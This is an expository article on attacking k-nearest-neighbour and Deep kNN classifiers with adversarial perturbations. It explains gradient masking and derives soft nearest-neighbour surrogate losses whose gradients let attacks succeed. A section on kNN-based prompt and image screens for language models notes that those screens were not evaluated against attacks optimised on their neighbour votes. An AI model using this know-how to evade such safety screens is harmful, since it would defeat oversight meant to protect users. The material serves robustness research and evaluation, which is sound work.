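# Soft Nearest-Neighbour Losses for Attacking k-Nearest-Neighbour Classifiers

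## Nearest-neighbour classifiers and adversarial perturbations

A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier stores labelled examples and labels a new input by a vote among the k examples closest to it. An attacker looks for a small change to the input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the vote wrong. Attacks on neural networks usually find such a change by following the slope of a smooth loss, a number that rises as the classifier does worse. The kNN vote has no useful slope to follow, because it stays constant as the input moves, then jumps when one example displaces another among the closest. Attackers therefore optimise a surrogate loss, a differentiable function that stands in for the error of the vote. Soft nearest-neighbour losses are such surrogates, and researchers use them both to attack kNN classifiers and to train networks that withstand the attacks.

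### The kNN rule

Let $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ be the stored examples. Each $x_i$ is a vector of numbers (the pixel brightnesses of an image, say) and each $y_i$ is one of $C$ class labels. Given a distance $D$, write $N_k(x)$ for the indices of the $k$ stored examples closest to an input $x$. The kNN rule returns the majority label among them:

$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_{c}\sum_{i\in N_k(x)}\mathbf 1[y_i=c],$$

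where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The hard error is 1 if $\hat y(x)$ differs from the true label $y$ and 0 if it does not.

The prediction depends only on which examples are in $N_k(x)$, not on their distances from $x$. Suppose $k=5$ and the five closest examples to a handwritten digit have the labels 4, 4, 4, 9 and 9. The classifier returns 4, whether the fifth neighbour is just behind the first or ten times as far away. An attacker needs to swap only one neighbour, because replacing one of the 4s with another 9 changes the answer to 9.

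The two common distances are Euclidean distance, which is the straight-line length $\|x-x_i\|_2$, and cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Cosine distance ignores the vectors' lengths. For vectors scaled to unit length, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both put the neighbours in the same order. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) rely on this equivalence in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, where they write their attack on deep features in Euclidean form and run it with cosine distance.

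The rule works on raw pixels when the images are simple. Sitawarin and Wagner measured 95.74% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale handwritten digits. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *ASK* that it works poorly on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The usual remedy is to compare learned features instead of pixels. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which outputs a vector, and training tends to bring inputs of the same class close together in the later layers. The classifier then uses $D(f_\lambda(x),f_\lambda(x_i))$ in place of $D(x,x_i)$, where $f_\lambda(x)$ is the output of layer $\lambda$.

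### Deep kNN

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, proposed running the vote in every layer at once. Their classifier, Deep kNN or DkNN, starts from a network trained in the ordinary way and records each layer's output for every training example. For a new input it then finds, separately in each layer, the $k$ training examples whose recorded outputs are closest by cosine similarity. Let $\Omega_\lambda$ be the list of the $k$ labels found in layer $\lambda$. For each candidate label $j$, DkNN counts the neighbours that disagree, over all $L$ layers:

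$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda=1}^{L}\bigl|\{y'\in\Omega_\lambda : y'\neq j\}\bigr|.$$

DkNN compares this count with the counts for a calibration set of labelled examples held out of training. The support for label $j$ is the share of calibration examples whose count of disagreeing neighbours is at least $\alpha(x,j)$, and DkNN predicts the label with the most support. Each of the $Lk$ neighbours either votes for $j$ or disagrees with it, so apart from ties the prediction is the label with the most votes summed over the layers. Wang and colleagues define DkNN directly as such a sum, over whichever layers the designer selects. The credibility of a prediction is the support for the winning label, and a low value is a warning that the training data give little evidence for any label.

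With $k=75$, the change of voting procedure barely affected accuracy on unaltered inputs. Papernot and McDaniel report 99.1% for DkNN on MNIST against 99.2% for the network alone, and 90.9% against 90.6% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They hoped DkNN would improve accuracy on altered inputs, because an image can fool it only by being close to examples of the wrong class in the early layers as well as the late ones. The early layers respond to low-level features that are hard to shift without visibly changing the picture.

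### Perturbations and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a vector $\delta$ that turns a correctly classified input $x$ into a misclassified one, $x+\delta$. Most papers measure its size by either the $\ell_2$ norm $\|\delta\|_2$, which is its Euclidean length, or the $\ell_\infty$ norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ lets the attacker change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, while an $\ell_2$ budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which can be spread over many pixels or concentrated in a few. The two norms can differ a lot for the same perturbation. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2 allows an $\ell_2$ length of up to $0.2\times\sqrt{784}=5.6$. Papers also use different brightness scales. The budget of 8 that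 Wang and colleagues use on CIFAR-10 means 8 brightness steps out of 255, or about 0.03 on the unit scale.

A fixed-budget attack takes $\varepsilon$ as given and tries to cause an error within it. For some loss $J$ that is high when the classifier does badly, it solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; J(x+\delta,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,$$

with the further condition that $x+\delta$ is still a valid image. Its result is a robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under the attack. A minimum-norm attack looks instead for the smallest $\|\delta\|$ that changes the label, and its result is a set of distances. Such an attack can nearly always succeed if nobody limits the distance, so an accuracy figure from it means little without the perturbation sizes beside it.

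Sitawarin and Wagner's $\ell_\infty$ attack has a fixed perturbation budget. Their $\ell_2$ attack instead adds the size of the perturbation to the objective as a penalty and adjusts the penalty's weight over five steps of binary search, raising it after a success and lowering it after a failure. This favours small perturbations but does not guarantee the smallest.

### Following the gradient

For a neural network, $J$ is usually the cross-entropy. The last layer outputs one score $z_j$ per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

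$$q_j=\frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_{m}e^{z_m/T}}.$$

The constant $T$ is the temperature, ordinarily 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $T=1$. At $T=0.5$ they become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, since a lower temperature concentrates the weight on the highest score. Cross-entropy is $J=-\log q_y$, the negative logarithm of the number that the true class receives. At $T=1$ it is 0.41 if the first class is the true one and 2.41 if the third is. (Soft kNN losses borrow this machinery, with distances to stored examples supplying the scores.)

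The gradient $\nabla_x J$ holds, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. The simplest attack, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, takes one step:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(x,y)\bigr).$$

The sign appears because of the $\ell_\infty$ budget. For small changes $J(x+\delta,y)\approx J(x,y)+\delta\cdot\nabla_x J$, and each pixel adds most to that sum if it moves the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction its own slope points. The weakness is that the slope at $x$ may be a poor guide to the loss at the far edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps of size $\kappa$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

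$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\Bigl(x^{(t)}+\kappa\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(x^{(t)},y)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The projection $\Pi$ brings the result back inside the budget. Under $\ell_\infty$, it clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and then to the valid brightness range.

In Papernot and McDaniel's experiments, repeated gradient steps reduced accuracy much more than a single step. On MNIST with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.25, one gradient-sign step cut the plain network's accuracy to 27.1%, while a hundred steps of 0.01 (the Basic Iterative Method, a version of the same loop) cut it to 0.7%. DkNN's accuracy on the same altered images was 54.9% after one step and 16.8% after a hundred. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for small $\ell_2$ perturbations, also cut the network's accuracy to 0.7%, but DkNN labelled 94.4% of its images correctly.

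These figures measure how well perturbations made for one classifier transfer to another, so it is easy to read too much into the last one. All three attacks targeted the network's output, and none pushed the input towards neighbours of another class. A search for small perturbations is especially unlikely to do so by accident, because it favours images that barely cross the network's decision boundary.

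Papernot and McDaniel also tried an attack designed for DkNN. It picks a "guide" image, the one from another class whose first-layer output is closest to the input's, and alters the input within the budget until its first-layer output approaches the guide's. This succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST inputs at a budget of 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN inputs at 0.1. They attributed the successes partly to the size of the budget, since many of the altered images had become ambiguous to humans too. Sitawarin and Wagner argue that imitating one guide is stricter than the attacker needs, because any large enough group of wrong-class neighbours will change the prediction. If they are right, the low success rate on MNIST is due at least as much to the weakness of the attack as to the robustness of the classifier. Running PGD on the kNN error itself would be a more direct attack, but it stalls because the slope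 of that error is zero almost everywhere.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights if it is a neural network. A kNN classifier has no weights, but Sitawarin and Wagner point out that its training set serves the same purpose, since an attacker who has the stored examples, the distance metric and $k$ can recompute every vote. Against DkNN, their attacker also has the network's parameters and the calibration set, though they consider the smaller items on this list less crucial.

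Wang and colleagues add a grey-box setting, in which either $k$ or the choice of layers used for the vote is hidden from the attacker. This setting is still generous to the attacker, who has the network's parameters, the similarity measure and the stored examples that the search runs over. Neither setting covers a defender who keeps the stored examples secret, so robust accuracies measured under them would not directly apply to that defender.

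### kNN as a safeguard today

Recent proposals use the neighbour vote to check a network's predictions, often where someone has a motive to interfere. *Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems* (Khan, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) applies DkNN to a network that predicts which of a base station's 128 narrow radio beams is best for each device, using signal strengths measured over a few wider beams. A jammer could distort those measurements, so Khan and colleagues run DkNN with $k=10$ on the network's layers and treat low credibility as a sign of a suspect input. In simulations of a district of Boston, they report robustness 8.5 times that of the network's softmax confidence at a credibility threshold of 0.2, and 3 times at 0.4.

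Their attack was a single gradient-sign step on the network's own loss and did not target the kNN stage. It is the weaker of the two gradient-sign attacks in Papernot and McDaniel's tests, where DkNN kept 54.9% accuracy on MNIST against one step and 16.8% against a hundred. The 8.5-fold gain is evidence that credibility detects perturbations meant for the network, but it does not show how well credibility would work against a jammer who optimised against the neighbour search.

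Some safeguards use only the distance to the nearest neighbours, without a vote over their labels. The detector in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) flags an input as out-of-distribution if the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference data, measured in feature space, exceeds a threshold.

Nearest-neighbour voting has returned in work on language models. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) screens prompts by comparing a model's hidden activations with those of a small bank of safe and unsafe prompts. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) describes a configuration with 50 examples per class, $k = 13$ and votes from nine layers, giving more weight to closer neighbours and to layers that separate the classes better. Ronchetti found that on harmful-content prompts of over 1,000 tokens,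 the hidden-state vote ranked unsafe prompts above safe ones only 55% of the time, close to chance, compared with 74% on short prompts. Length alone caused these failures, without an attacker optimising the prompts.

Gradient attacks can change a pixel's value by 0.03, but they do not transfer directly to written prompts because words cannot be changed by such small amounts. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026), a detector from the software company Intuit, uses the same method for text and images. It calculates the share of malicious examples among the input's nearest neighbours in each of a range of the underlying model's layers, then averages those shares. For images, an attacker with a copy of the model can differentiate every step from the pixels to those layers, so only the nearest-neighbour vote lacks a usable gradient. With Phi-3.5 as the underlying model, SALLIE caught all 646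 malicious images in its test set but wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. Azov and colleagues took some of the malicious images from public benchmarks and made the rest by rendering a benchmark's text prompts as pictures under a fixed protocol. Neither procedure involved tuning the pixels against SALLIE's neighbours.

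## Why the kNN error gives gradient methods nothing to follow

Five stored examples on a line can show the problem. Class A has examples at −1, −3 and −3.2, and class B has examples at 1.5 and 1.6. The classifier uses $k=3$. The clean input is −1, and its true label is A. Its distances to the A examples are 0, 2 and 2.2, and its distances to the B examples are 2.5 and 2.6, so all three votes go to A.

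If the input moves right by $t$, its distances to −3 and −3.2 grow by $t$ and its distances to the B examples shrink by $t$. The example at 1.5 replaces the one at −3.2 when $2.2+t=2.5-t$, at $t=0.15$, but A still wins by two votes to one. The example at 1.6 replaces the one at −3 when $2+t=2.6-t$, at $t=0.3$, and B takes the majority. Moving left only takes the input further from class B. The true boundary is therefore at −0.7, and the smallest perturbation that changes the label is 0.3.

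| Input | Three closest examples | Votes | Hard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −0.85 | −3.2, −3, −1 | A, A, A | 0 |
| −0.85 to −0.7 | −3, −1, 1.5 | A, A, B | 0 |
| above −0.7 | −1, 1.5, 1.6 | A, B, B | 1 |

The hard error has slope 0 at the clean input and on both sides of the boundary at −0.7, even as close as −0.701 and −0.699. A gradient-sign step therefore moves the input by $\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(0)=0$, and repeating the step in PGD doesn't help. A random start can succeed only if it happens to land past the boundary, because the gradient won't move it there. With a budget of 0.4, a start drawn uniformly from the interval between −1.4 and −0.6 has a one-in-eight chance of doing so.

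### Order-k Voronoi cells

The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. For a set $S$ of $k$ stored examples, the order-k Voronoi cell is the region of inputs that have exactly those examples as their $k$ nearest:

$$V(S)=\{x:\|x-x_i\|_2\le\|x-x_j\|_2\ \text{ for all } i\in S,\ j\notin S\}.$$

Squaring both sides of an inequality cancels the term $\|x\|_2^2$ and leaves

$$2(x_j-x_i)\cdot x\;\le\;\|x_j\|_2^2-\|x_i\|_2^2,$$

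which is linear in $x$. Each inequality keeps the input on one side of a flat wall halfway between $x_i$ and $x_j$, and there are $k(n-k)$ of them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, use this description to treat the kNN rule as a partition of space into convex polyhedra with a constant prediction on each. Convexity depends on the Euclidean distance: the cells need not be convex under other norms, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) note in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*. The flatness of the error does not depend on it, because the vote is a function of $S$ alone.

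The vote is constant within a cell, so the gradient of the hard error is zero at every interior point. The walls between cells have no volume, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. On a wall between a correctly labelled cell and a mislabelled one, the error jumps from 0 to 1 and has no gradient. Other walls separate cells with the same majority, like the one at −0.85 in the example, and the error does not change there.

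Researchers who train distance metrics ran into this problem long before anyone attacked kNN classifiers. In *Neighbourhood Components Analysis*, Goldberger, Roweis and colleagues (2004) wanted to tune a matrix that transforms the space before the classifier measures distances. They aimed to reduce the leave-one-out error, which is the error on each stored example when the others vote on it. They observed that an infinitesimal change in the matrix "may change the neighbour graph" (the record of which examples are neighbours of which) and so alter the error "by a finite amount". An attacker varies the input rather than the metric, but either change affects the vote only through the order of the distances, which can only change in jumps. Goldberger and colleagues addressed the problem by replacing the hard choice of neighbours with a soft one.

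### Searching cell by cell

An attacker could avoid using gradients by finding the closest point to the input in every cell that has a wrong label, then keeping the closest of these. This is practical for $k=1$ because each stored example has one cell. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) describes the smallest perturbation as the shortest distance from the input to the cell of a wrong-class example.

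For larger $k$, there can be as many cells as there are ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ stored examples. With 2,000 stored examples, that is 2,000 cells at $k=1$, about 1.3 billion at $k=3$ and about 265 trillion at $k=5$. Each cell needs its own convex optimisation (a quadratic programme, for $\ell_2$ perturbations), with 5,991 constraints at $k=3$. Yang and colleagues found that a single cell is quick to solve and that the number of cells dominates the running time.

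In low dimensions the bound is far too high. The five-point example has ten possible sets of three neighbours but only three cells, because the three nearest points on a line are always consecutive. In the plane, the diagram's total complexity grows only in proportion to $k(n-k)$, a result that *Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams on Triangulated Surfaces* cites. In three dimensions, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Geometry on the Proof Complexity* (2020) shows that an order-4 diagram can have at least on the order of $n^2$ non-empty cells, while "n choose 4" grows as $n^4$.

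In high dimensions, every one of the "n choose k" cells may exist. Suppose the stored examples are the corners of a convex solid, and a flat plane touches the solid at exactly $k$ of them. An input far enough out on the other side of the plane has those $k$ corners as its nearest neighbours, so their cell is not empty. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) recounts a classical construction, the cyclic polytope, in which such a plane exists for every set of $k$ corners, provided $k$ is at most half the number of dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 dimensions, so all the cells can exist for any $k$ up to 392.

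Real images are unlikely to be arranged so neatly, and many of the cells might be very thin. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) derives a minimum dimension for making every set of $k$ items retrievable by a guaranteed margin, and this minimum depends on $n$, $k$ and the margin. But an exact search cannot skip a cell just because it is thin, since the classifier is wrong in any cell with the wrong label.

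A neural network in front of the vote adds a different difficulty because linear constraints on the features do not become linear constraints on the input, as Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) point out in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*. The inequality above now contains $f_\lambda(x)$ in place of $x$, so a wall that is flat in feature space is generally bent or curved in input space. The cell may also split into separate regions. For example, if a feature is the square of a pixel value, a cell containing all feature values above 1 corresponds to two regions of input space, one below −1 and one above 1. A convex solver is therefore no longer guaranteed to find the closest point, even when the attacker already knows which $k$ neighbours to aim for.

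### Gradient masking

A gradient attack on the hard error never moves the input, so the five-point classifier's robust accuracy would stay at 100% for every budget, even though a perturbation of just over 0.3 is enough to fool the classifier. This is called gradient masking, which means that a classifier still has errors but lacks gradients that lead to them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partially. They call gradients "shattered" when a non-differentiable step makes them missing or wrong, as the kNN vote does.

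Of those defences, thermometer encoding is the most similar to the kNN vote. It turns each pixel's brightness into a row of zeros and ones. Small changes in brightness usually leave the row unchanged, so the encoding, like the vote, is flat with jumps. Its designers' own attack left a CIFAR-10 network with 50% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when calculating the network's output but replaced each step with a ramp when calculating the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% at the same budget. The network was no weaker than before, so the 50% reflected only the first attack's failure to find a direction to follow.

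They also list symptoms of masking, and the five-point example has several. With a budget of 1, random sampling finds an error 35% of the time and the gradient attack never does, although random sampling should not find errors that a gradient attack misses. The gradient attack's success rate also stays at zero however large the budget is, when it should rise with the budget and reach 100% if the budget is unlimited.

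Some common checks for masking would miss it in a kNN classifier. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, a method that estimates the slope from differences in the loss over small random steps, here between 0.0001 and 0.001 long. SPSA was the weaker attack on every type of model but one, and the paper takes this as evidence that only that type masks its gradients. On the hard error of the five-point classifier, a step of that length from the clean input falls far short of the wall at 0.3, so SPSA would measure a slope of zero too. Both attacks would fail, and comparing them would show no sign of masking. A better check starts from an input that the classifier already mislabels and moves back towards the clean one, since this doesn't need a slope.

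Borrowing perturbations from another model does not settle the matter either. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, gave a nearest-neighbour classifier MNIST images that an attacker had altered to fool an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on attacked images. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 the network's accuracy was 0% and the nearest-neighbour classifier's was 78%. The second figure cannot be its robust accuracy. A budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, to which the classifier must give a single label, so no classifier can withstand all attacks of that size on more than about a tenth of the digits. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell did fool it with an attack of their own, which repeatedly finds the current neighbours and moves the input away from those of the true class and towards the others. (Some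 of the resulting images had begun to look like digits of the target class, so not every one of those errors is a fault in the classifier.)

Sitawarin and Wagner reached a similar conclusion about defences that run kNN on network features. They found that DkNN and two related schemes could all "appear falsely robust" under a weak attack, and that none looked more robust than an adversarially trained network under their improved attack. They also found that a differentiable objective does not remove the problem entirely, because the network that computes the features gives the loss local minima where an attack can stall without finding an error. They call this a mild form of gradient obfuscation.

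### Requirements for a surrogate

An attacker needs a function $g(x)$ that is negative where the kNN rule is right, positive where it is wrong, and rises steadily in between. It must have a usable slope at the clean input, because the attack starts there. Differentiability alone does not guarantee this. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports ordinary networks, trained to read marks on ballots, that were so confident that their gradients were exactly zero in floating-point arithmetic. A non-zero slope is also not enough if it points the wrong way. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes fully differentiable models that kept 80–90% accuracy under standard PGD even though they were fully breakable.

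The surrogate must also depend on the neighbours that vote, including those that will vote once the input has moved. A failed attack on a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) shows why. The LID score is computed from an input's distances to its $k$ nearest neighbours and tends to be higher for adversarial inputs. The detector's designers tried to evade it by adding this score to an attack's loss, but the attack never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues explain that the gradient refers to the current neighbours, and the direction that improves the distances to them is a poor guide to a better set. They then ignored the detector and perturbed images only to make the network misclassify them with high confidence. Perturbations no larger than 0.015 reduced the network's accuracy to 2%, and the detector classified 97% of the altered images as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered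 ones.

Finally, $g$ should change sign near the true boundary. In the five-point example, a natural first attempt compares the squared distances to the nearest example of each class:

$$g_1(x)=(x+1)^2-(x-1.5)^2=5x-1.25.$$

This has a healthy slope of 5 everywhere, but it changes sign at 0.25. An attacker who stopped there would report a perturbation of 1.25 when 0.3 is enough. The function ignores the examples at −3 and 1.6, and they are the pair that decides the vote. With two classes and $k=3$, the winner is whichever class has its second-nearest example closer to the input, which suggests

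$$g_2(x)=(x+3)^2-(x-1.6)^2=9.2x+6.44.$$

The formula changes sign at exactly −0.7, but it holds only while −3 and 1.6 are the second-nearest examples of their classes. When another example replaces either one, the gradient changes abruptly. The gradient also depends only on that pair, so it carries little information about other neighbours that are about to enter the vote. With ten classes, or DkNN's 75 neighbours in each of several layers, no single pair decides the outcome. Soft losses instead spread the weight over many examples, which introduces some error in where the sign changes.

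*Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* criticizes continuous approximations because they "cannot find the optimal perturbation". This is right about guarantees, since a smooth loss cannot certify that no shorter perturbation exists. But the attacker can check every candidate with the real kNN vote, so a misplaced boundary in the approximation need not produce false successes. It instead leads to perturbations that are longer than necessary or, under a fixed budget, to inputs that are counted as robust because the attack missed a misclassification within that budget.

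## Soft neighbour assignment and the loss it yields

The kNN rule gives each stored example a vote of 0 or 1. Soft assignment replaces the vote with a weight that falls smoothly as the example gets further from the input. The total weight on examples of the input's own class, written $p$, then varies smoothly, so an attacker can differentiate it. The formula is older than the attacks and comes from research on learning a good distance for kNN.

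### Picking a neighbour at random

Goldberger and colleagues introduced soft assignment in neighbourhood components analysis (NCA) to tune their transformation matrix, $A$. Each stored example $i$ picks one other example $j$ at random and copies its label. The chance of each pick is a softmax over negative squared distances:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{-\|Ax_i-Ax_j\|_2^2}}{\sum_{m\neq i}e^{-\|Ax_i-Ax_m\|_2^2}},\qquad p_{ii}=0.$$

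An example cannot pick itself, since it would then nearly always copy the right label. Its own-class probability is the chance that it picks an example of its own class:

$$p_i=\sum_{j:\,y_j=y_i}p_{ij}.$$

A small change in $A$ now makes a small change in every $p_i$, so gradient methods can tune the matrix. Goldberger and colleagues considered maximising either $\sum_i p_i$, the expected number of examples that copy the right label, or $\sum_i\log p_i$, the log-probability that all of them do.

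In the five-point example, with no transformation, the example at −1 has an 89% chance of copying an A. This is the lowest chance of a correct label among the five, because the other two A's are 2 and 2.2 away and the nearest B is 2.5 away. The other four examples each have a chance above 99% of copying the correct label. The expected number correct is therefore 4.89 out of 5, and the chance of getting all five right is 89%.

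Goldberger and colleagues found that the two objectives led to very similar matrices and accuracy. Salakhutdinov and Hinton's *Learning a Nonlinear Embedding by Preserving Class Neighbourhood Structure* (2007) replaced the matrix with a neural network that turns an MNIST image into 30 numbers. Nearest-neighbour classification on those numbers had an error rate of 1.08%, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. They found that the expected number correct worked slightly better as an objective than the sum of logarithms. They suspected that outliers caused the difference, because $\log p_i$ becomes hugely negative for an example with no others of its class nearby, and one such example can dominate the sum.

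The gradient of the first objective already contains the feature that later troubles attackers. With $x_{ij}=x_i-x_j$, it is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial A}\sum_i p_i=2A\sum_i\Bigl(p_i\sum_m p_{im}\,x_{im}x_{im}^{\top}-\sum_{j:\,y_j=y_i}p_{ij}\,x_{ij}x_{ij}^{\top}\Bigr).$$

The first inner sum stretches the space along the directions from $i$ to all its likely picks, and the second shrinks it along the directions from $i$ to its classmates. If $p_i=1$, all the likely picks are classmates, so the two sums cancel and $i$ stops influencing the matrix. Training therefore concentrates, as it should, on the examples still at risk of misclassification.

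### The soft nearest neighbour loss

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, took the logarithmic objective from Salakhutdinov and Hinton, averaged it over a batch of $b$ examples and added a temperature $T$:

$$\ell_{\text{sn}}=-\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|_2^2/T}}{\sum_{m\neq i}e^{-\|x_i-x_m\|_2^2/T}}.$$

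Here $x_i$ can be a raw input or its representation at some hidden layer. At a low temperature the smallest distances determine the loss, and raising the temperature gives distant examples more influence. The loss is low whenever each example is closer to some examples of its own class than to those of other classes, so a class may form several widely separated clusters. A kNN classifier can also handle such clusters, which makes the loss a natural stand-in for its error.

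Frosst and colleagues used the loss to measure how far the classes overlap inside a network, and as an extra term in training. At every evaluation, they ran gradient descent on the temperature $T$ and kept the value that made the loss smallest. This step is unsuitable for an attack. If the stored example closest to a single input has the right label, the loss on that input falls to zero as $T$ falls to zero, so minimising over $T$ would pick the temperature at which the loss is flattest.

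### Moving the input

An attacker keeps the distance and the stored examples fixed, moves the input $x$, and raises the loss instead of lowering it. The input is not one of the stored examples, so nothing has to be left out of the sums. With $y$ the true label, write

$$S_{\text{own}}=\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}e^{-\|x-x_i\|_2^2/T},\qquad S_{\text{other}}=\sum_{i:\,y_i\neq y}e^{-\|x-x_i\|_2^2/T},\qquad p=\frac{S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{own}}+S_{\text{other}}}.$$

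Three losses suggest themselves. Two are the NCA objectives with the sign reversed, $1-p$ and $-\log p$. The third is the log-odds of picking a wrong neighbour,

$$\log\frac{1-p}{p}=\log S_{\text{other}}-\log S_{\text{own}}.$$

All three losses rise as $p$ falls, so the same perturbation maximises all of them within a given budget. They differ in the gradient an attacker follows to find it.

The log-odds is the easiest to differentiate. Each exponential has gradient $-\tfrac2T(x-x_i)\,e^{-\|x-x_i\|_2^2/T}$. Dividing the sum of these gradients by $S_{\text{own}}$ gives

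$$\nabla_x\log S_{\text{own}}=\frac2T\,(m_{\text{own}}-x),$$

where $m_{\text{own}}$ is the mean of the own-class examples, each counted in proportion to its exponential. The same holds for the other classes with their weighted mean $m_{\text{other}}$. On subtraction $x$ cancels:

$$\nabla_x\log\frac{1-p}{p}=\frac2T\,(m_{\text{other}}-m_{\text{own}}).$$

The gradient points from the local centre of the right class to the local centre of the wrong ones. Writing the log-odds as $r$, the other two losses are $-\log p=\log(1+e^{r})$ and $1-p=1/(1+e^{-r})$. Their derivatives with respect to $r$ are $1-p$ and $p(1-p)$, so by the chain rule

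$$\nabla_x(-\log p)=\frac2T(1-p)(m_{\text{other}}-m_{\text{own}}),$$

$$\nabla_x(1-p)=\frac2T\,p(1-p)(m_{\text{other}}-m_{\text{own}}).$$

If the classifier runs on network features, the two means are feature vectors, and backpropagation multiplies the result by the transpose of the network's Jacobian, which describes how each feature changes with each pixel. Some papers weight unit-length features by $e^{\cos/T}$, the exponential of their cosine similarity divided by $T$. This is equivalent to using squared distance at temperature $2T$, because squared distance is twice cosine distance for unit-length vectors.

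### Fading at the clean input

An attack starts from a safely classified input, where the factor $1-p$ is close to zero. In the five-point example at $T=1$, the clean input has $p=0.997$. The log-odds has a slope of 5.2 there, while $-\log p$ and $1-p$ both have a slope of about 0.016. At $T=0.25$, the slope of the log-odds is 20 and the slope of $-\log p$ is about $3\times10^{-10}$.

The gradient of $1-p$ has an extra factor $p$, so it also shrinks when $p$ is close to 0. This fits Salakhutdinov and Hinton's guess about outliers, since an example with $p$ near 0 contributes little to the gradient. The shrinking matters less to an attacker, because the attack has usually succeeded by the time $p$ is that small.

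A small gradient does not always harm an attack. The three gradients differ only by positive factors, so they have the same sign at every pixel. A gradient-sign step, and therefore a whole run of PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, is in exact arithmetic the same for all three losses. The fading causes trouble in three situations:

- Rounding can remove the gradient. In single precision, any $p$ within about $3\times10^{-8}$ of 1 is stored as exactly 1, and a program that calculates $-\log p$ from it gets zero. If the nearest own-class image is at a squared distance of 30 and the nearest other image is at 50, then at $T=1$ the weight on the other classes is already about $2\times10^{-9}$.
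- An attack may add the loss to something else. A penalty on the length of the perturbation, as in many $\ell_2$ attacks, easily outweighs a slope of $10^{-10}$.
- An attack on DkNN may add up one loss per layer. The factor $1-p$ then silences the layers in which the input is safest, even if those are the layers that still have to change their votes.

The log-odds avoids all three if the attacker calculates the logarithm of each sum directly and subtracts.

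### Evidence from Gaussian kernels

The exponential of a negative squared distance, also known as the Gaussian or RBF kernel, is used in other classifiers too. A kernel support vector machine computes a score $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_iy_ie^{-\gamma\|x-x_i\|_2^2}+b$ with learned weights $\alpha_i$, where $\gamma$ corresponds to $1/T$. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, trained two such machines on a two-dimensional toy dataset, one with $\gamma=10^2$ and one with $\gamma=10^4$. Both classified every test point correctly. They then ran gradient descent on each machine from the same two points. With $\gamma=10^2$, the wider kernel, both points reached the decision boundary. With $\gamma=10^4$, the points either moved away from the boundary or took many more steps to reach it.

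Where the gap between the classes is wider than the kernel, every exponential in this machine's score is close to zero, so the score is flat. Soft assignment divides by the total weight, so in the middle of the same gap $p$ is near one half and the gradient of $-\log p$ is large. That gradient shrinks instead near the stored examples of the input's own class.

Han and Rubinstein's remedy works against both kinds of fading. With several classes, they followed the gradient of the ratio $f_i/f_j$ between the scores of the current class and a rival class. They rejected the difference $f_i-f_j$ because both scores can fall together without changing order. The soft-assignment counterpart is $S_{\text{own}}/S_{\text{other}}$, and descending it moves the input in the same direction as ascending the log-odds. Han and Rubinstein couldn't use their ratio with two classes, where one score is the negative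 of the other. In soft assignment, $S_{\text{own}}$ and $S_{\text{other}}$ are separate positive numbers, so the ratio also works with two classes.

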